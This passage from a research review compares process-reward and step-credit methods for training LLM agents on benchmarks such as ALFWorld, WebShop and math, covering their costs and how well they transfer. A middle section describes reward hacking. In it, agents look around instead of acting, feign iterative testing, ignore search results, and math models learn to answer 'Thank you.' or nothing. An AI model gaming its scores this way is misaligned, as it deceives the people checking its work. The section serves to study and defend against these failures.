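FAULT beat ordinary GRPO by 41.7 points on ALFWorld, but much of this gain came from learning to diagnose errors, which raised GRPO's result by 22.3 points without any step penalties. The fairer comparison is with a GiGPO agent that had also learned to diagnose errors. FAULT beat that agent by 10.4 points, or 14 of the 134 test tasks. On search questions, FAULT did worse than both the GRPO and GiGPO agents that had learned to diagnose errors.

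Zhu and colleagues call the prepared agents imperfect controls. The ALFWorld figures average three evaluations per task, which does not measure variation between training runs. The lead also depends on how strong the penalties are at each stage. In the full method, they start weak, rise to a peak and then fade to zero. A variant with constant strength reached 79.1%, slightly less than the prepared GiGPO agent, but it comes from an earlier set of runs, so other differences may have contributed.

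FAULT saves no rollouts here, since the comparison holds the number of training updates fixed. Its agent did learn to finish sooner, averaging 12 steps per training episode in the last ten updates, compared with about 22 for GRPO. But the agent also has to write three diagnoses per rollout, or about 61,000 for the 20,480 rollouts in 160 updates. The preparation took another 2,880 rollouts, each diagnosed by a stronger model.

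### Do longer tasks benefit more?

In the invented task with independent decisions, the advantage of step labels grew quickly with the number of decisions. FAULT's results seem to fit this. It beat the prepared GiGPO agent by 10.4 points on ALFWorld, where episodes could last 30 steps, and by 5.0 on WebShop, where the limit was 15, but trailed it by 2.7 on search questions, where the limit was 4. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the error is harder to find in a long failure because it could have occurred at more steps, while in a short one the outcome comes soon after the mistake.

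These tasks differ in much more than length. On WebShop, FAULT also trained on a graded reward that gives credit for partly matching products, while the comparison systems did not. If we count only fully correct purchases, FAULT's lead over the prepared GiGPO agent falls to 3.5 points.

Comparing GiGPO with GRPO removes the difference in rewards. Among the prepared agents, GiGPO led by 9.0 points on ALFWorld, 1.3 on WebShop and 0.8 on search, so its lead was again larger on longer tasks. This pattern did not hold for an unprepared 1.7-billion-parameter model, with which GiGPO was 1.5 points behind GRPO on ALFWorld, 12.3 ahead on WebShop and 1.8 behind on search.

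The evidence within ALFWorld is mixed too. An agent needs more actions to find and place two objects than to place one, so DM-PRM should help most on two-object tasks. In familiar rooms, its gain over GRPO was smallest on these tasks, at 17 points, and largest on examining an object under a lamp, at 53. In unfamiliar rooms, both gains were about 50 points. On WebShop, DM-PRM's gain was largest, at more than 20 points, when the shopper asked for three product options. That could be because of the number of steps or the number of details to get right.

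*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested step credit on research questions that can require so many searches that the agent has to summarize its history. Each summary cites the earlier turns that mattered. The training algorithm compares the citations in successful and failed rollouts of the same question. It gives more credit to turns cited only in successful rollouts and stronger penalties to turns cited only in failed ones.

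On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit beat the best comparison system by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. One of the comparison systems also summarized its history but gave every turn the same credit, so Self-Credit led it by at least as much. The test set has only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions. The gains are respectable but no larger than those on some much shorter tasks.

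None of these experiments varied length while keeping the kind of task, the reward and the model the same, so they can't show whether length itself matters.

### Large gains and null results elsewhere

The largest reported saving is in mathematics. *Rewarding Progress* found that online training with progress scores was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with outcome rewards, and produced a model that was more than 6% more accurate. This saving may not apply to agents that use tools, since a partial solution in mathematics is easier to resume than a live environment.

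In robotics, by contrast, step rewards can come from outcomes alone. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, trained a classifier to distinguish actions in successful episodes from those in failed ones, and rewarded the robot for actions that resembled the successful ones. Training converged roughly twice as fast as with the outcome reward alone, although the classifier had no information beyond past successes and failures. This fits Jia and colleagues' argument that ordinary algorithms don't use all the information in outcomes.

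Other attempts to give each step its own credit have gained little or made matters worse. Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, list these ALFWorld success rates:

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one advantage per rollout | 72.8% | 77.6% |
| PPO, step credit from a trained critic | 54.4% | 80.4% |

With the smaller model, PPO, which uses a critic to assign credit to each step, did 18 points worse than GRPO. With the larger model, PPO did slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the variation Qi and colleagues report for GRPO. PPO and GRPO also differ in other ways, so the critic may not explain the whole gap.

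EMPG, which adjusts each step's advantage according to the agent's uncertainty, reached 73.7% with the smaller model, less than a point above GRPO and well within the variation between results. The differences were larger on individual task types, with EMPG 20 points worse at examining objects under a lamp and 16 points better on two-object tasks. Uncertainty can indicate where a decision was difficult, but not whether the agent chose well.

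On WebShop, EMPG led GRPO by 4 points. On ALFWorld, GiGPO did much better than both, at 86.7%, and Qi and colleagues' own method reached 92.2%. Whether giving different steps different credit improves training, and by how much, therefore depends on what the scores measure and how accurately they measure it.

### What the scores cost

Li and colleagues estimate that the coach costs $50 to $150 per training run with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A mathematics run of 106 updates takes 8 to 12 hours on eight H100 processors. The main bottleneck is the coach calls, which add 2 to 5 seconds each.

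Their estimate of 3,000 to 10,000 coach calls per run is too low for the settings they report. Each update uses 32 problems with two rollouts each, so 106 updates produce 6,784 rollouts. At 3 to 9 calls per rollout, that makes about 20,000 to 61,000 calls. Their estimate matches a single pass through the 512 training problems, which would produce 1,024 rollouts and about 3,000 to 9,000 calls.

The $50 estimate fits the corrected, higher count better. Li and colleagues assume prices of 7.5 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. If $50 paid for only 3,000 calls, each would cost 1.7 cents, enough for more than 200,000 input tokens. At the corrected count, each call costs about a quarter of a cent, which would pay for 10,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens, a more plausible amount for reading an action and writing a critique.

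MAPPA's coach costs about $2.50 per 1,000 scores, compared with 4 cents for DM-PRM's decision model, which does not write out a critique. Fan and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 find the first error in each log, which cost $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 logs. At that rate, judging all 19,200 rollouts of an ALFWorld run would cost roughly $200 to $520. A typical request to Claude took 7 to 10 seconds, compared with about 0.3 seconds for the decision model.

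MAPPA discards some of the actions it scores. When parallel workers produce different numbers of actions, its software trims every worker's data to the smallest of those numbers to keep the training system from stalling.

A simple condition shows when scoring pays off. Let $f$ be the fraction of the original number of rollouts that a method needs to reach the same success rate, and let $c$ be the cost of scoring a rollout divided by the cost of generating and training on it. The method reduces the total cost if

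$$f(1+c) < 1$$

To reach 80% success, DM-PRM needed 58% as many rollouts as GiGPO, and scoring took less than 2% of its training time. If each rollout takes about as long under both methods, DM-PRM's total training time is about 59% of GiGPO's. SHARP's individual credit nearly doubled the time per training batch, so it would have to reach the same result in about half as many batches to avoid increasing total training time.

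### More rollouts or better scores?

Few studies repeat their training runs often enough to measure such savings precisely. Zhang checked 42 papers on credit assignment and found repeated training runs in 1 of the 15 on reasoning and 9 of the 27 that dealt wholly or partly with agents. The sample is not random, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. But results can vary widely between runs, as GiGPO's do on WebShop, so a difference of 5 points between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

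Most comparisons also give every method the same number of rollouts but let the method with step scores use extra compute for scoring. The extra compute hardly matters for DM-PRM, because GRPO could generate at most about 2% more rollouts in the time DM-PRM takes for scoring. It matters much more for methods that write several diagnoses of each rollout or rerun the task without one agent. GRPO could use the same compute to try each task more often, which would also leave it with fewer groups in which every rollout has the same outcome.

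In a survey, Zhang found no systematic study of whether a fixed budget is better used for more rollouts or for more precise credit assignment. Zhang conjectures that more rollouts may be better for short reasoning tasks and more precise credit assignment for long agent tasks. Testing this would require training runs at several task lengths, keeping the total budget fixed and varying its split between rollouts and scoring at each length.

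## Can agents earn high scores without doing the task?

A per-action score reduces the amount of training an agent needs only if higher scores reflect better performance on the task. Agents can often raise their scores without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent can do this without intending to cheat, because training makes high-scoring actions more likely regardless of why they scored well.

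### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that is safe to add. The developer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. An action that leads from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the change in potential on top of the task's own reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

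where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem states that any policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that must travel along a row of four places to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and every other move loses 1 point. To speed up learning, a developer might add 3 points for each move forward along the row. Alternatively, the developer could assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four places and 9 to the goal, so that a move forward along the row earns 3 extra points and a move back loses them.

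| Extra reward | Straight to the goal | With one detour (a move forward and back) | Effect of each further detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 95 | −2 |
| 3 points for each move forward | 106 | 107 | +1 |
| Change in potential | 106 | 104 | −2 |

With the plain bonus, every detour earns a point, so without a step limit, a bicycle that goes back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal. If the extra rewards come from potentials instead, their sum along any route is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Every route to the goal then gains the same 9 points, so a detour is as much of a disadvantage as it was without the extra rewards.

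Something similar happened in a real 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

The theorem requires every ending to have the same potential. Otherwise an agent could earn extra reward by running out of time in a promising position, such as standing in front of the right cabinet with the cup in its hand. Training must also maximize the total reward over the rollout, as with the progress scores described earlier.

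If these conditions hold, inaccurate potentials can slow learning, but they can't make a bad policy the best one. A developer could therefore ask a judge to rate the agent's situation instead of its action, and use the change in the rating as the extra reward. The rating would have to depend only on the situation, not on how the rollout later ended. Exact progress scores already have this form, with a fixed policy's chance of success as the potential.

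MAPPA's coach scores actions, so it doesn't provide this protection. DM-PRM doesn't either, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. With both methods, the scorer's mistakes can change what the agent ends up doing.

### A rule that rewarded looking around

Fan and colleagues showed this by replacing DM-PRM's decision model with a simple rule. In ALFWorld, a step scored 0 if nothing happened, the output was not a valid action, or the action and the environment's response both matched those of an earlier step. Every other step scored 1. The training software processed and weighted these scores in the same way as the decision model's.

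Within eight updates, the agent had dropped actions that had no effect, faster than it did with the decision model. But it also looked around, examined things and checked its inventory more often. These actions satisfy the rule because they return new information, but too many of them use up the episode. The decision model scores such steps near zero, and with it their share fell from 23% of all steps to 3%.

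| Scores added to GRPO | Success in familiar rooms | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Rule | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Decision model | 72.1% | 82.9% |
| Decision model, reworded question | 72.9% | 77.1% |

The figures are from iteration 60, with one training run per row. Training with the rule had barely improved on the untrained model's rates of 7.6% and 4.8%. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, though repeated runs are needed to be sure.

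Every update included the outcome reward, but this did not prevent the failure. Most early groups contain no success, so the rule provides nearly all of the signal about which valid actions to prefer. An agent that spends its steps looking around then rarely succeeds, which leaves few successes to correct its behavior.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the agent gamed the rule but not the decision model. This holds for a small agent and the length of training they tried. However, in the WebShop pilot, training with the same decision model led an agent to browse instead of buy, until they changed what each step was compared with.

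### Judges that reward the appearance of good work

More capable judges can fail in a similar way. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos, with a judge scoring every turn. The scores encouraged the agent to inspect the footage, reason and reflect. After update 30, they kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent continued to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. Inspecting the footage is useful, but the agent did so much of it that it may have run out of turns for the edit.

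An agent can also imitate the signs of careful work. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), part of the reward depends on whether a language model judges that the agent repeatedly tried to fix a problem and tested the result. An agent can mislead this judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it, then ignore the results and guess the answer from memory.

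Language-model judges also tend to favor longer answers and text that resembles their own. An agent trained on such a judge's scores could learn to write longer answers without making more progress on the task. In MAPPA, the coach gave higher scores for regression tasks, which raised a similar suspicion of bias, but the evidence did not establish one.

A judge that knows an episode failed might mark down every action in it. Fan and colleagues checked for this in ALFWorld and found that actions that had no effect received the same scores in successful and failed episodes. But such actions are the easiest to judge, so knowing the outcome could still influence the score of an action whose value is unclear.

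### How adding up scores can end in an empty answer

The way an algorithm combines scores can create an incentive that is absent from the individual scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, and used it to train models on about 8,000 competition-style math problems. When they credited each step with the sum of its own and later scores, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, average accuracy on five tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

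The scorer gave high scores to steps in which the model thought about the problem and low scores to mistakes in the solution. Training therefore shifted the model toward thinking steps until it stopped attempting solutions.

Cheng and colleagues' remedy, PURE, credits the steps according to the weakest one. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$ and $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the credit is

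$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice, PURE uses a smooth version that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores. The scores in this example are invented.

| Step | Score | Sum of own and later scores | Credit from the weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a plan | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Restates the plan | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
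| Sets up an equation | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Makes a mistake | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Continues from the mistake | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives the first step a large positive credit even though the solution is wrong. Using the weakest step's reward instead makes every step up to the mistake less likely, much as an outcome reward would.

The new rule also stops the model from earning more by adding planning steps, but it still rewards giving up. If the model stopped after the first two steps, the lowest score would be +0.8, compared with −0.5 for trying and failing.

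In the experiments, training with the weakest-step rule and no outcome reward stayed stable much longer, but around update 270 the scores rose while accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The scorer processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't take into account that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every experiment that relied on the scorer alone.

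They then added an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems, which kept training stable. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average accuracy on the five tests, using the best checkpoint of each run.

| Training reward | All five tests | Without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome on every problem | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Step scores only | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Step scores, and outcome on a tenth of problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

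Most of the combined reward's advantage comes from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% with the combined reward and 60% with either of the others. Two other models gained about 2.5 points on the remaining four tests, so the combination probably helps, but by less than the headline figure. The version that summed scores collapsed at update 25 with or without outcome rewards.

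MAPPA also adds up scores, so the same risk would grow if its agents had more than a few actions each.

The weakest-step rule is harder to apply to agents. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to train a scorer from final answers, on the assumption that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is correct. But an agent in ALFWorld can open the wrong cabinet and still succeed. If that step had the lowest score in the rollout, the rule would reduce the credit for every step before it.

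### DeepSeek's objections and what has changed

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in developing *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), a reasoning model, but abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek did so because individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and because using a model as the scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires extra machinery to retrain it. DeepSeek instead trained R1-Zero, the first version of the model, with fixed rules that checked the answer and the format.

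Defining a step is rarely hard for agents, because the software already divides a rollout into messages and tool calls. Judging a step has become easier in some environments, where the scorer can read what an action did. Retraining is not always necessary, since DM-PRM uses a general-purpose model unchanged.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that a data-analysis agent trained with step scores was more accurate than one trained with outcome rewards alone, reaching 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another. With outcome rewards alone, the agent's outputs became less varied and its reward stopped rising after 200 updates, while step scores kept the outputs more varied and the reward rising.

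Reward hacking remains a problem. *RLVP* (2026) describes most learned step rewards as fragile when an agent trains hard against them, and the video-editing agent is a recent example. DeepSeek's claim that reward hacking is inevitable doesn't hold for every training run, since DM-PRM's agents were still succeeding after 150 iterations. But a good result early in training doesn't show that a scorer will remain reliable.

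### Defenses and what they give up

The simplest defense is to keep the outcome reward and reduce the weight of the step scores over time. For the video-editing agent, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* lowered the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. This mitigated the reward hacking, but the agent's average score on three types of task was 0.568, barely above the 0.559 with outcome rewards alone. The agent also loses the step scores late in training, when the remaining mistakes may be the hardest to find.

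This defense also needs an outcome check that the agent can't exploit. In one PURE run with doubled step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates after these solutions first appeared.

Zhu and colleagues cap the total penalty from FAULT's step scores, so every success scores above every failure when whole rollouts are compared. But FAULT also compares actions taken in similar situations, using discounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a success 20 steps away is worth 0.36. An action with a penalty of 0.4 would then score −0.04, less than an action without errors in a failed rollout, so the formulas allow a failure to outscore a success in this second comparison.

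FAULT bases the penalty on errors per step so that an agent can't reduce it just by stopping early. But an agent that makes two errors in 10 steps could halve its error rate by adding 10 harmless steps, unless the diagnoser counts those as errors too.

If the reinforcement-learning update excludes the agent's diagnoses, the agent gets no direct reward for reporting fewer errors, but it also gets none for diagnosing errors more accurately. It could still learn to make the kinds of mistakes that it tends to miss in its diagnoses.

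*Lean4AgenticRL* adds automatic checks for common tricks, such as repeating the same command or running commands that do nothing. A step that fails a check scores −1, and any other step scores 0, so the agent can't accumulate points by satisfying the checks. But the checks catch only tricks the developer anticipated. If the agent rarely succeeds, penalties alone may also teach it to do as little as possible.

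*RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses step scores to find new behavior but not to decide what the final agent learns. They first trained a WebShop agent on step scores alone. Its success rate rose and then fell, while its scores kept climbing. The scorer had learned to give step scores that added up to the outcomes of recorded rollouts, but this evidently did not make it reliable on the new behavior that training produced.

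RSPO works in a cycle:

1. A copy of the agent trains on step scores for three updates.
2. The copy attempts tasks, and the software stores its rollouts with their outcome rewards in place of the step scores.
3. The original agent trains on outcome rewards for three updates. Seven eighths of its data come from its own rollouts and one eighth from the copy's, with preference for those that earned the highest rewards.
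4. The updated agent starts the next cycle.

If the step scores mislead the copy, its rollouts fail and earn low outcome rewards, so the original agent does not learn to imitate them. If the scores lead the copy to a solution that the original agent would not have found, the original agent can learn from it.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RSPO raised GRPO's average success rate over three runs from 69.0% to 74.7% on ALFWorld and from 65.1% to 70.6% on WebShop. But the 150 updates in each comparison include only the original agent's training. Training the copy requires about 150 more updates and separate rollouts.

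In a further test on WebShop, the copy was trained on outcome rewards instead of step scores. Success was 64.1%, no better than with GRPO alone, so the extra training does not explain the gain. The 6.5-point advantage of step scores is still uncertain, because results varied by more than 4 points between runs.

RSPO also doesn't use per-action rewards for their original purpose of identifying which actions led to success when it trains the final agent. That training uses GRPO, which gives every action in a rollout the same advantage. The step scores still help the agent find more successes to learn from.

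## Do the gains carry over to other kinds of task?

Per-action rewards could generalize across domains in three ways, and each has to be tested with its own experiment. The training recipe could work again in a second domain, one scorer could judge actions in several domains, or an agent trained in one domain could get better in another.

| What carries over | What happens in the new domain | Comparison that tests the claim |
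|---|---|---|
| The recipe | The developer writes new scoring instructions and trains new agents | Agents trained with and without per-action scores, in each domain |
| The scorer | The same scorer judges actions of a kind it has not learned to judge | Its accuracy against that of other scorers, or the success of agents trained on its scores |
| The agent | The agent attempts the new tasks without further training | The original model, an agent trained elsewhere on outcomes and an agent trained elsewhere on per-action scores |

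A training recipe that carries over saves design work, but the developer still has to train the agent in the new domain. A scorer that carries over also saves building a new one. If the agent's own skills carry over, it may need no further training for the new domain.

### Using the recipe again

Li and colleagues trained their mathematics and data-science teams separately, each from the original models, so MAPPA's results are evidence only about the training method, not about whether skills learned in one domain carry over to the other. They suggest that training with a coach can work in both domains, but without a comparison to teams trained on the outcome alone, they don't show that scoring single actions helps in both.

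The mathematics team trained only on AIME problems, and its gains on the AMC, a different competition, are gains on new problems in a familiar domain. The same three agents follow the same instructions on both tests and give the same kind of answer. To test transfer to a new domain, researchers could give the trained problem solver, code executor and verifier the data-science team's jobs of data engineer, modeler and analyst. One of the mathematics teams started from Qwen3-4B, as the data-science team did, so the untrained data-science team could serve as the comparison.

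DM-PRM provides better evidence for the recipe because Fan and colleagues trained agents with and without step scores in both of their domains. The scores raised the final success of GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO in both domains, and GRPO gained the most.

The same way of designing rewards can also help in one domain and hurt in another. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) averaged the outcome with three simple measures and trained models on the result. For agents, the measures were the average step scores in the first, middle and last third of the rollout. Success rose from 76.6% to 88.1% in ALFWorld and from 21.1% to 37.9% in ScienceWorld. For mathematics, the measures included whether the answer was in the required box and whether the solution contained markers such as "Step 1". A model trained this way on MATH, a set of competition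 problems, solved 54.9% of the test problems, compared with 59.1% for a model trained on the outcome alone.

The two domains used different measures, so the fall in mathematics may be due more to the measures than to the domain. Either way, a developer can't assume that adding some intermediate rewards will help. Cheng and colleagues' own method, DERL, has a small language model propose a reward formula, trains agents with that formula and rewards the proposer according to the agents' success. DERL reached 60.5% on MATH, slightly above outcome training. But it has to search for a new formula in each domain, and every formula it tries requires a training run.

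*On Learning to Think with Action Process Reward Models* applies the same method to text games and tool calling. The method starts with records of successful actions that lack the reasoning behind them. A model writes the missing thoughts and is rewarded when they make the next recorded action more probable. The resulting agents did at least as well as agents trained on records with complete reasoning. However, the comparison is with supervised training, so it doesn't show whether these rewards work better than an outcome reward in either domain.

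### One decision model, two sets of instructions

DM-PRM used the same decision model for household tasks (ALFWorld) and shopping (WebShop), but Fan and colleagues changed the question, the log format, the weight of the step credit and the baseline. The baseline had to change because an untrained agent's purchases score badly. They wrote the ALFWorld question once, checked it on 240 rollouts and kept it. WebShop took more work, since the usual shortening would have left only one or two of the ten products on a page of search results, and they had to shorten each field separately.

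The decision model's knowledge therefore carried over without further training, but people supplied a new definition of a good step. This is still useful, since writing a question takes much less work than labeling thousands of steps. However, two environments and one small agent are limited evidence that a scorer is general-purpose.

Oh and colleagues avoid the question by taking a score, which they call the progress advantage, from a model's earlier training. They tested it on five agent benchmarks, covering shopping, tool calls, customer service, security and diagnosing why teams of agents failed. It beat dedicated reward models without any training for these tasks. But the best way of combining token scores varied, so a developer with a new task would not know in advance which way to use.

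### Trained scorers outside their training data

Scorers trained on labeled steps depend more on what the labels cover. Most of the evidence comes from ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution or recognize that there is none. Fan and colleagues cite its finding that trained process reward models did worse than prompted language models outside the reward models' training data.

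*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports ProcessBench results for many judges, including its own method, TIPS. The numbers below are F1 scores, which combine accuracy on flawed and correct solutions.

| Judge | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Olympiad-level problems (OmniMath) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's estimated step labels | 62.5 | 7.7 |
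| 7B scorer trained on human step labels | 68.2 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 87.3 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | 89.8 | 69.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 85.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained with TIPS | 89.5 | 80.0 |

The Math-Shepherd scorer is almost useless on the hardest problems. But the prompted GPT and Claude models also lose 12 to 21 points on them, so much of the decline in the other rows may be due to harder mathematics. The scorer trained on human labels did better on grade-school problems (68.2) than on MATH (62.6), which contains the kind of competition problems its labels came from. Moving away from the training data evidently matters less when the new task is easier.

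Training can also improve a judge on problems outside its training data. TIPS used only 3,200 solutions to MATH problems and raised the small model's score on OmniMath by 20.6 points. Perhaps writing out its reasoning before each verdict teaches the judge to check solutions in a way that works on other problems too, whereas a scorer that outputs only numbers can learn superficial features of its training solutions. The paper's ablation on a related model fits this explanation, since the same training raised the average ProcessBench score by 13.9 points with written reasoning and by 0.7 points without it.

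These results all come from mathematics. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested other subjects in *VersaPRM* and found that existing process reward models, most of them trained on mathematics, did poorly. On multiple-choice law questions, weighting a vote among several answers by a mathematics reward model's ratings improved accuracy by 1.3% over a simple majority vote. Using ratings from VersaPRM, a model trained on synthetic reasoning examples from many domains, improved it by 7.9%. This is a good argument for broader training data, but it does not by itself show that a reward model can judge a domain missing from that data.

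### Do scorers work for agents that use tools?

TIPS also improved judges of agent rollouts, but it trained them separately, on 2,905 rollouts from HotpotQA, GAIA, BFCL and τ²-Bench. The test, AgentProcessBench, uses the same four sources. The researchers removed training tasks whose wording closely matched a test task, so the judges faced new problems from the same sources. TIPS therefore shows that its method for training judges works for both mathematics and agent tasks, but the paper reports no agent results for the judge trained on mathematics.

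The gains were also smaller. For three models, average accuracy at finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, reaching at most 49.1%. One model lost 3.2 points on HotpotQA but gained 17.2 on GAIA. The paper attributes this to the looser link between steps and outcomes in agent tasks. For example, an agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, and then no single recorded step is clearly wrong.

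Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) compared step and outcome scorers on tool use in *ToolComp*. Their benchmark has 485 questions that require a chain of calls to tools such as a calculator, a search engine and Python. They trained both scorers from the same 8-billion-parameter model on artificial examples, and GPT-4o judged and corrected the steps. Each scorer then chose the best of 30 attempts at every question. With attempts from the original model, the step scorer's choices were correct 42.65% of the time and the outcome scorer's 23.89%. With attempts from a fine-tuned model, the step scorer reached 60.25%, about 11 percentage points more than the outcome scorer.

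Nath and colleagues describe this as better generalization, but both scorers were trained and tested on tool use, so the result concerns new questions within one domain. The scorers also only chose among finished attempts. The researchers left training an agent on the scores to future work.

The advantage also depends on how the step scores become a score for the whole attempt:

| Score of an attempt (fine-tuned model) | Correct choices |
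|---|---|
| Its highest step score | 60.25% |
| Its average step score | 25.74% |
| Its lowest step score | 23.68% |
| The product of its step scores | 23.06% |

The step scorer would have done much worse than the outcome scorer with any rule except taking the highest step score. PURE uses the lowest score in mathematics, but in tool use that rule penalizes attempts that recover from a bad search, and it would have eliminated the whole benefit. The highest-scoring step tended to come late in the attempt, where it is a better guide to the final result, so part of the step scorer's success may come from scoring how the attempt ended.

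More recent evidence suggests that a scorer's training method affects how well it handles unfamiliar tools. In *ToolPRMBench* (2026), prompted commercial models judged tool use best overall, although scorers trained specifically for tools also did well. Scorers trained to imitate labeled examples tended to overfit, while reinforcement learning looked more promising on data unlike the training set. This agrees with the TIPS results in mathematics.

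A scorer may still transfer better than an agent. *AgentRM* (2025) found that fine-tuning an agent improved its performance on the tasks it trained on but made it worse at others. Fine-tuning a reward model and using it to guide the agent's search was more robust. Across nine tasks, including web navigation, household planning and text games, the best of three approaches learned step scores from a tree search. The agent can't forget anything in this setup because its parameters stay the same, but it loses that protection when the scores are used to train it.

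### Unfamiliar rooms and unfamiliar tasks

Fan and colleagues tested their ALFWorld agents in rooms absent from training. These are the average success rates over three runs, with the original model for comparison:

| | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% |

In unfamiliar rooms, DM-PRM's step scores raised GRPO's success rate by 29.2 points (95% interval 23.4 to 35.1), so the agent had clearly learned more than the layout of its training rooms. But the six task types and the commands were the same as in training, so this is transfer within one domain. It is also an easy form of transfer, because GRPO and GiGPO did about as well in the new rooms as in the old ones. DM-PRM also beat GRPO on WebShop's held-out goals, but these can be close to the training goals,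 involving the same product with different options.

Leaving whole task types out of training is a harder test. Cheng and colleagues trained agents on four of ALFWorld's six task types and tested them on the other two, and they divided ScienceWorld's task types similarly. The table compares these results with those of agents trained on all task types and tested on new variants of them.

| Training reward | ALFWorld, all types trained | ALFWorld, new types | ScienceWorld, all types trained | ScienceWorld, new types |
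|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 71.1% | 29.7% | 13.7% | 10.9% |
| Outcome averaged with step scores | 85.4% | 30.5% | 31.3% | 18.0% |
| GiGPO | 83.2% | 48.0% | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| RLVMR | 87.9% | 56.3% | 34.4% | 26.5% |
| DERL, one formula throughout | 89.1% | 65.0% | 43.0% | 30.1% |
| DERL, a new formula each round | 88.3% | 76.4% | 95.3% | 31.3% |

RLVMR is the clearest case of a process reward here. The agent tags each action, and a rule-based check scores the step. On new task types, RLVMR beat outcome training by 26.6 points in ALFWorld and 15.6 in ScienceWorld. But Cheng and colleagues copied the RLVMR and GiGPO figures from the RLVMR paper instead of rerunning those methods, so differences in training could account for some of the gap.

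Improvement on trained tasks did not reliably predict improvement on new ones. Averaging in step scores added 14.3 points in ALFWorld when the agent had trained on all task types, but only 0.8 on new types. The version of DERL that changes its formula each round had a 95.3% success rate on trained task types in ScienceWorld and 31.3% on new ones. GiGPO, which derives its step comparisons from outcomes, did better than GRPO on new types in ALFWorld but worse on new types in ScienceWorld.

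DERL did best on new task types in both environments, even though it combines its measures into a single reward for the whole rollout. That reward reflected the quality of the agents' steps but did not credit each step separately. What a reward measures may therefore matter more for transfer than how finely it divides the credit.

### From one environment to another

An agent that moves from household tasks to web shopping faces different commands, observations and goals. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of transfer using only outcome rewards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO in one environment and tested it in others, repeating each experiment three times.

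| Trained in | Success in ALFWorld | Success in WebShop | Success in Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| ALFWorld | 73.0% | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| WebShop | 10.8% | 58.0% | 12.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | 48.5% |

Training in one environment greatly improved success there but usually reduced it in others. The starting model had already been trained briefly on WebShop, so its fall from 34.4% to about 15% there shows that it forgot a skill it had only just learned. Liu and colleagues repeated the study with a model that had first learned from demonstrations, and added ScienceWorld. Across both studies, success fell in 16 of the 18 cases where a model was trained in one environment and tested in another, and rose by at most 1.5 points in the other two.

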